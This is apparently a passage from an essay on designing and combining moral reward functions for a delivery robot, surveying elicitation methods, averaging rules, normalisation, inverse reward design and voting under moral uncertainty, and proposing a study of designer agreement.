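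Agents trained on the final weights landed the spacecraft on the pad 63 per cent of the time for the six people who saw the coefficient, and 20 per cent of the time for the five who didn't. Results within the group of five seem to have varied widely, even though all five had advanced degrees, the same expert to satisfy and the same eight quantities to weigh. The published standard error for that group is what we would expect if one person's agents nearly always succeeded and the other four people's nearly always failed. The practitioners who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

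### Asking for choices and predicting behaviour

Starting with the choices and working back to the numbers may be easier. If Elif says a shortcut that gains 10 points is worth a 1 per cent risk of injury, Elif's penalty for an injury must be below 1,000. Each answer rules out part of the range. If we begin with a range from 10 to 1,000,000 and always ask about the middle on a logarithmic scale, then after five answers the top of the remaining range is only about 1.4 times the bottom.

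*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a way to do this for several weights at once. The process helps non-experts list what they care about, choose outcomes that measure it, and then compare possible results. A program tracks all the weights that fit the answers so far and picks questions that narrow them down. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a list of twenty harms should still be manageable.

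The process seems well suited to comparing designers because it would give each person a range instead of a single number that looks more precise than it is. If Elif's range is 200 to 400 and Frank's is 300 to 2,500, they may not disagree. However, the questions that narrow a range most are near the person's break-even point, where the people who chose between kidney patients were least consistent. One careless answer could permanently rule out the right weights unless the program asks again.

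Designers also need to predict what their numbers will do. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this with people who had no expertise in AI. Participants set rewards to produce a given behaviour, and judged whether rewards they were shown would produce a given behaviour. They also did both tasks with goals, which describe the desired result. They did about as well with rewards as with goals, though they strongly preferred goals.

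This is more encouraging than the results from the experts with food and water, but the problems were simpler. Rani and colleagues considered only tasks in which the result of every action is certain, so nobody had to weigh a small chance of harm against a gain. They also count rewards as correct even if the intended behaviour only ties for best. By that standard, giving 0 for everything is correct, because every behaviour is then equally good. They call such rewards underspecified. A robot's rewards are underspecified in this way if they include no penalty for injuries and a harmful route is as quick as a harmless one.

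Watching the trained robot doesn't always reveal the problem. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model wrote the rewards for a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch. The robot scored at least 75 per cent on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. People who rated videos of such care tasks often misjudged how well the robot had done, partly because force is hard to see. Any penalty for pressing too hard was evidently below the break-even point, which happens most easily when the penalty is left out.

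## Combining several designers' numbers

A team that collects moral rewards from several people must combine their lists into one, because it has only one robot to train. Much of this work happens before any averaging, because each step in collecting the numbers removes a different source of disagreement.

| Step | Disagreement it removes |
|---|---|
| Describe every outcome in full | Designers picture different injuries under the same words |
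| Fix a unit and a zero | Designers pick different moduli |
| Ask for exchange rates and check them against each other | Designers make slips when scaling one number to another |
| Ask again some weeks later and average the answers | Designers waver (averaging two answers halves this part of the variance) |

What remains after all four steps is mostly lasting disagreement about how bad the outcomes are.

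### Fixing the scale

The team can tell everyone that a delivered parcel earns 8 points and a day on which nothing happens scores 0. Another reference point among the harms, such as a bruise, would also help, but if the project leader announces that a bruise is −50, the designers can no longer record how many parcels they think a bruise is worth. They should settle that figure together, perhaps by discussing what risk of a bruise the robot may run to deliver one parcel.

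The team can then ask for exchange rates instead of free numbers. Nebel's *Extensive measurement in social choice* describes the standard way to build a scale with meaningful ratios, which is to compare combinations of things, as we do when we lay rulers end to end. For harms, the question might be "How many bruises, to different people, would be as bad as one broken arm?" This assumes that twenty bruises are twenty times as bad as one, but an agent that adds up penalties will treat them that way anyway. People respond weakly to large numbers of victims, so it is safer to ask about small multiples, link them into longer chains and check each chain with a direct comparison.

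If the list is long, the team may want to give each designer only part of it. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can distort the combined scores even when everyone agrees. In its example, two people agree that four items are worth −2, −1, 1 and 2. The first person scores only the first three items and, using a different zero, writes −3, −2 and 0. The second scores only the last three and, using a different unit and zero, writes 0, 4 and 6. If we rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 and then average them, the gaps between neighbouring items are in the ratio 1:4:1, although both people think it is 1:2:1.

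Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable method that rescales each person's scores separately can avoid such errors. The solution is to use the items that both people scored. The gap between the second and third items is 2 on the first person's scale and 4 on the second person's, so we should halve the second person's numbers. A team that divides up its list should therefore have everyone score the same few reference outcomes.

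### Three ways to average

Grace and Hugo join Dan, Elif and Frank, who set penalties of 150, 250 and 2,000 for an injury. Grace sets the penalty at 300 and Hugo at 50,000, and all five use the same unit. The table shows three ways of combining their numbers and, for each, the highest risk of injury the robot would accept for a shortcut worth 10 points.

| Method | Penalty | Highest risk accepted | Penalty if Hugo writes 500,000 |
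|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10,540 | 0.09% | 100,540 |
| Geometric mean | 1,024 | 1.0% | 1,623 |
| Median | 300 | 3.3% | 300 |

Hugo's number accounts for 95 per cent of the arithmetic mean. Designers can also shift the mean by exaggerating. Knowing the other four numbers would let Elif set the mean to 250 by writing a bonus of 51,200 points for injuring someone. With the median, Elif can't gain anything by exaggerating.

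The geometric mean is a compromise that gives the same answer whether we average points per injury or injuries per point, but it becomes 0 if even one designer writes 0.

So far the median and the geometric mean look safer, but both can override a view that every designer holds. Suppose three designers each consider a different harm especially serious, and the robot must choose between causing all three harms and causing a sprained wrist.

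| Harm | Designer 1 | Designer 2 | Designer 3 | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Broken vase | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Bruise | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 2.2 | 1 |
| All three | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Sprained wrist | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

All three designers would choose the sprained wrist, but a robot trained on the medians or the geometric means would instead lie, break the vase and bruise someone. This can't happen with the arithmetic mean, because if every designer's total is better for one policy, the average total is better too.

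No method of averaging both guards against Hugo's 50,000 and always respects unanimous views. I would start by asking Hugo to explain that number. Then I would compute all three averages and see whether the robot behaves differently under them, since the choice of average matters only if it does.

The median has another weakness when only a few people have scored an outcome, because a single scorer then sets the penalty alone. To limit each person's influence, Allouah and colleagues replace the median with the number *z* that minimises

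*z*² / (2*L*) + sum of the distances from *z* to each person's score

This stops any one person from moving the result by more than *L*. It works by pulling the result towards zero, which is reasonable for videos on a website, one of its applications, but would be dangerous for penalties. If *L* is 10 and only one designer thinks of scoring a gas leak, at −1,000, the robot's penalty for the leak will be just 10.

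### When the designers have no common unit

Averaging raw numbers gives the most influence to the designer who uses the largest ones. Designers A, B and C set penalties of 5, 50 and 50 for a bruise and 10, 100 and 1,000 for a broken arm. On the staircase, A and B would rather take a one in ten chance of breaking the person's arm than bruise them for certain, and C would rather cause the bruise. The average penalties are 35 for the bruise and 370 for the arm, so risking the arm has an expected penalty of 37 and the robot bruises the person. The robot follows C's preference over A's and B's because C's 1,000 makes up 90 per cent of the total for the arm.

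The arithmetic mean also depends on each designer's arbitrary unit. With it, a broken arm equals 10.6 bruises, but the figure would be 17 if B had used A's unit. The geometric mean gives 4.3 either way. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, studied rules for combining values when each person's zero is meaningful but their unit is arbitrary. If all values are positive, the only continuous rules consistent with unanimous preferences are equivalent to weighted geometric means. If values can be positive or negative, the only such rule is to follow one person and ignore everyone else. Combining lists that mix rewards and penalties therefore requires a common unit or an assumption about how people's units compare.

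Normalisation supplies such an assumption. Range normalisation divides each person's numbers by the gap between their best and worst outcomes, and variance normalisation divides them by their standard deviation. If the list of outcomes includes "nothing happens", averaging the normalised numbers makes a broken arm as bad as 2.9 bruises under range normalisation and 2.8 under variance normalisation. In both cases, the robot does what A and B want.

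The assumption is that everyone has the same amount at stake in the list as a whole, so C's 1,000 for a broken arm reflects about as much concern as A's 10. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy paper, distinguishes three ways to understand this assumption. It may be a claim that people's values actually compare this way. It may be a fairness rule that stops someone with very strong preferences from always winning, even if their preferences really are stronger. Or it may be a way to reach a decision when there is no fact about how the values compare.

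The paper judges methods by whether they give each view an equal say, and argues that range normalisation fails this test. In its example, Sophie has 99 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism and 1 per cent in an absolute ban on acts such as lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony, while the absolutist scale has only "permitted" and "forbidden". Range normalisation makes both scales equally long, so it treats the lie as being as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian view, and Sophie must tell the truth. Variance normalisation gives less weight to a view with only two categories.

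One objection to normalising is that some views hold that more is at stake, and we can't be unfair to a view. In practice, normalising can also erase a designer's opinion. If the team has fixed the value of a parcel and B's penalties are ten times A's, B thinks harms matter ten times as much relative to work as A does. Normalising would remove that difference, so it makes sense only when the team doesn't know what the designers' units mean.

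### An equal say for minorities

Even lists of equal size may not give everyone equal influence. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people judged 13 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used about 18 million of these judgments from 1.3 million people. The method estimates how much weight each person gives to features such as the victims' ages, averages these weights, and chooses the option that scores highest under the average.

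Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed averaging between two groups, each with a single shared view. They found that the minority wins a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, and that it wins fewer of them as the groups' views move apart. From their model, we can calculate that a minority of 30 per cent wins 26 per cent of disputes if the groups agree on half of all cases, but only 13 per cent if they agree on one case in six. This happens because the opposed parts of the two groups' lists cancel out in the average, and what remains mostly favours the majority.

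The groups may also misreport their weights to get a better result. Feffer and colleagues found that whenever this strategic misreporting has a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. Picking one person at random to decide each case would give the minority influence exactly proportional to its size and give nobody a reason to lie, but few people would want a robot's treatment of them to depend on chance.

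*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses voting rules that cover a series of decisions, so that a minority can win its share of them over time. The researchers tried these rules on the Moral Machine data. They used a model of each country's preferences as a voter, because 13 answers per person are too few to model individuals accurately. They warn that the experiment does not show that such models are ready for use.

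### Panels that revise their estimates

Before combining the numbers, the team can let the designers reconsider them. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, each member of a panel writes an estimate alone and gives reasons. A coordinator shows everyone the spread of estimates and the reasons, without names, and each member revises their estimate in private. After two or three rounds, the coordinator usually takes the median.

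Such a panel would probably catch Hugo's 50,000 if it was a slip, and would show that Dan had imagined a bruise and Frank a fractured skull. Because no one has to argue with a confident colleague in person, it also avoids some of the rise in dollar awards that occurred when mock jurors talked face to face.

The evidence that the Delphi method improves judgment comes mostly from questions with known answers. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi panels were usually more accurate than a plain average of first estimates. Designers have no known answer against which to check a penalty for a broken arm. Members' numbers also tend to move towards the middle of the group, and the team can't tell from this movement whether members have learned something or given in. The team should keep the first-round numbers, because only those are independent.

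### Treating a designer's numbers as evidence

The methods so far produce one list. Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, instead produces a range of rewards that the designer might have meant. It assumes that the designer tested the written reward in some training environment and was satisfied with the behaviour. For each candidate for the true reward, a program works out how good that behaviour would be, and sets

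probability of writing this reward ∝ exp(β × value of the resulting behaviour)

where β is larger for a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into a probability for each candidate.

Suppose Elif tested a penalty of 250 and Frank tested one of 2,000, both only in the corridor where a shortcut worth 10 points carries a 5 per cent risk. Any penalty above 200 produces the same behaviour there, so Elif may have meant 2,000 and Frank may have meant 250. The difference between their numbers is therefore no evidence that they want different things.

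In a new environment, the robot draws a sample of candidate rewards and plans for the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world. The designer had seen only dirt, grass and the target, but the test maps were also 5 per cent lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly went round it. Both did worse when a program first classified the terrain they saw as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program sometimes mistook lava for the target. The other robot did worse because the classification made it harder to work out which rewards would explain the behaviour in training and how uncertain to be about them.

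The drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Planning for the worst case also depends on where zero is set. If we assign zero to one of two actions under every candidate reward, the robot will choose that action unless the other is better under all of them. In the researchers' trials, setting zero at the average of what the robot had met in training worked best.

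*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) extended the method to several written rewards. A person writes a separate reward for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them. A program calculates how well each candidate reward explains each written reward, multiplies the results for each candidate, and plans with the average of the resulting distribution.

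Thirty people tried writing separate rewards for five grid-world environments, and sixty tried the same method with a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments, and it reduced the shortfall from the best possible behaviour in new environments by 69.8 per cent. Separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. A team could likewise ask for separate penalties for the corridor, the staircase and the kitchen.

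However, each set of rewards came from one person, and the researchers showed that person the behaviour the rewards were supposed to produce. If we fed in rewards from Elif, Frank and Hugo, the program would treat them as three attempts to describe the same true reward, with independent mistakes, which is the assumption we would least like to make about a moral disagreement.

### Staying uncertain when designers conflict

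Multiplying probabilities fails when two rewards conflict, because every candidate then explains at least one of them very badly. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) argue that the robot should instead become less certain, and give the example of an assistant booking a flight for Alice.

| Flight | Penalty if hours matter 9 times as much as dollars | Penalty if dollars matter 9 times as much as hours | Average |
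|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 82 | 18 | 50 |
| $2, 5 hours | 47 | 23 | 35 |
| $6, 2 hours | 24 | 56 | 40 |
| $9, 1 hour | 18 | 82 | 50 |

Alice said she wanted the shortest flight but has usually taken cheap ones. Averaging the reward inferred from her statement with the one inferred from her past choices selects the $2 flight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather have the assistant treat every trade-off between the two rewards as possible, recognize that any of the four flights could be right, and ask Alice.

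Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, mixes the behaviour that two rewards produce, rather than the rewards' numbers. It picks a random share, say 30 per cent, and simulates runs, 30 per cent of them from an agent trained on the first reward and 70 per cent from one trained on the second. It then finds a single reward that would explain the whole mixture. Repeating this with other shares gives a distribution of rewards. The researchers proved that an agent following any reward in this distribution scores at least as well on the true reward as an agent following the worse of the two original rewards.

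The basic version can miss some of the exchange rates in between if the two rewards conflict about several things. A variant covers them by also considering lists that take some weights from one reward and some from the other, but it lacks the basic version's guarantee.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested seven methods in a toy kitchen where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. With one reward for cake and another for toast, the robot should make dough, which is useful for both, and then stop until it learns more. The two versions of their algorithm were the least likely to let the toast reward overwhelm a smaller cake reward, though the robot sometimes did nothing. A robot facing a moral choice often won't have time to stop and ask, but if it is unsure whether its designers would accept a risk, it can at least prefer actions it can undo.

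### Letting moral theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider an agent whose designer is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has its own reward function and a credence, the probability that the theory is correct. Adding up the rewards would favour whichever theory uses bigger numbers, so Ecoffet and Lehman want each theory's influence to depend only on its credence. We can apply their methods to a team by replacing the theories with designers and the credences with equal shares.

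In Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode. At every step, a program trained to promote the outcomes that theory favors uses some of the budget to vote for or against each available action. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

Variance voting doesn't allow tactics. It has three steps:

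1. For each theory, estimate the total reward that would follow from each action.
2. Subtract the average over all the actions, and divide by the theory's typical spread across the situations the agent meets.
3. Multiply by the credences, add up the results and take the best action.

Ecoffet and Lehman tried both Nash voting and variance voting on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit some people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. With Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence determined the action regardless of how many people were on the track, because each theory's best strategy was to use its whole budget on its favourite action. In a version with three options, the agent never chose the compromise. With variance voting, the agent's choices depended on the numbers of people, and it chose the compromise in the three-option version.

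The weakness of variance voting is that an option nobody wants can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button, which utilitarianism scores at −300 and an opposing theory, deontology, at −10. Pressing it is never the best option under either theory, but its presence often made the agent stop diverting the trolley. In a single decision with ten people on the track and no button, utilitarianism's vote for diverting is exactly as strong as deontology's vote against. Adding the button increases the spread of utilitarianism's scores so much that its vote becomes less than a third as strong as deontology's. A team that normalises by variance would have the same problem if it added a massacre to its list of harms, because designers who gave the massacre an enormous penalty would have less influence on the penalty for bruises.

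### Ranked priorities and hard limits

Some designers will refuse to give a death any finite number, as many people did in IDinsight's surveys. An enormous number would be a poor substitute, because one designer's nearly infinite penalty would control the team's average. *Statistical normalization methods* describes a similar problem for someone who is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism but gives a one in a million chance to the view that a lie is justified only if it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If we take the expected value on the obvious common scale, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions.

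Designers can instead rank their priorities. In Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method for several values, the agent finds the policies that do best on the most important value, chooses among those using the second, and so on. Designers have to agree only on the order. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the order is the same in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than somebody's welfare. A strict order also lets the smallest difference in a higher value override all the lower ones, so a robot that put safety first might never leave its charging station.

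A hard limit avoids this by allowing a small amount of risk. Suppose the team requires the chance of killing someone to stay below one in a million per day, and lets the robot earn as many points as it can within that limit. The limit still implies a penalty, in points, for a death. If raising it to two in a million would let the robot deliver five more parcels a day, worth 40 points in total, then a team that refuses to raise it is treating a death as at least as bad as losing 40 million points. The team would be wise to calculate this figure and show it to the designers.

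Limits have other drawbacks. The robot gets no extra reward for being safer than the limit requires, and the team has to specify what the robot should do in an emergency when every option exceeds the limit. The designers may also choose different limits. Using the strictest one lets any member veto a looser limit, while using the median can override nearly half the team on the question they care about most.

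Some methods that look like rules still depend on a numerical weight. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a program that plays the video game Pac-Man. It learns one policy for scoring points and another from demonstrations in which Pac-Man avoids eating ghosts, and a third component decides at each moment which policy to follow. Somebody still has to choose a setting in that component, which determines how much scoring points matters relative to not eating ghosts.

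### The objection to averaging moral views

When five people measure a table, we average their results because we think the table has one length and their errors will cancel. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) object to treating moral judgments this way. They criticize Delphi, a language model whose makers trained it on people's verdicts about everyday situations and took the majority view of three annotators as the correct answer. Talat and colleagues argue that people work out ethics through debate and by dissenting from what others accept. An average records opinion at one moment and leaves out the arguments. In the past, the average opinion would also have favored many things we now consider wrong.

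One reply is that some of the disagreement is error rather than a difference in moral views. Some people misread a question or change their answers from week to week, and averaging is a good way to deal with this error.

Another reply is that the robot has to do something on the staircase. If the team doesn't combine its members' views, one person's numbers will decide, probably those of whoever wrote the code. The combined number is a compromise between people who have to share a robot, and nobody needs to claim that it is true. I find this convincing up to a point, but a compromise has to be fair to those who lose, and Feffer and colleagues' results suggest that simple averaging often isn't fair to them. Feffer and colleagues want the groups to deliberate as well as vote.

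Talat and colleagues also ask who is responsible for an automated moral judgment, since a program can't be responsible. A team can answer this better than a crowd of anonymous annotators because it can publish each designer's list and reasons, say who chose the method of combining the lists, and set a date for reopening the question. The published lists will also show any split into two camps, which the average would hide.

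### A direct study of agreement

No study has asked several designers to set moral rewards independently for the same outcomes on a common scale, but one would not be hard to run. Forty designers would be a reasonable number, with ten each from engineering, ethics, safety work and the people who would share a building with the robot. They should come from different organisations and not see each other's answers. The standard error of the spread between designers would be about 11 per cent of the spread with forty people, compared with about 24 per cent with ten.

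The list would contain 24 outcomes (eight minor, eight moderate and eight serious), each with a paragraph stating who is hurt, how badly and for how long. Designers would be told that one delivered parcel is worth 1 point, that an uneventful day is worth 0, and that later rewards count in full. They could decline to give an outcome a number and instead state the highest risk of it they would accept. Another twenty designers would get the same list without the unit, to show how much of the scatter comes from designers choosing different units.

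In each session, the designers would first write their penalties, then answer a dozen exchange-rate questions about pairs of outcomes, and finally say what the robot should do in thirty situations with risks from one in ten to one in a million. They would repeat this a month later with the outcomes in a different order. The researchers would then compute the exact best policy for each list of penalties, in a simulated building small enough to allow this, so that chance variation in training doesn't affect the comparison.

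| What to compare | Measures of agreement |
|---|---|
| Penalties | Typical ratio between two designers' penalties for the same outcome; absolute-agreement ICC of the logarithms, for the whole list and for each level of severity |
| Exchange rates | Typical ratio between two designers' rates for the same pair; consistency ICC of the logarithms of the penalties |
| Policies | Share of situations in which two designers' robots act differently; points each designer would lose by using the other's robot |

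The researchers should report each typical ratio, and the share of situations in which the robots differ, both between two designers and between one designer's answers on two occasions. If two designers typically differ by a factor of 3, and one designer's answers on two occasions differ by a factor of 2.5, then about 70 per cent of the variance between designers comes from individual designers wavering. The researchers can also use the situations in the third part to check whether a robot trained on a designer's numbers would do what that designer wants.

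The researchers could use the same data to test the ways of combining numbers. They could repeatedly draw two panels of five designers, combine each panel's penalties by the mean, the geometric mean, the median and variance voting, and count how often the two panels' robots act alike for each method. They could also ask designers on neither panel which robot they would rather work beside.
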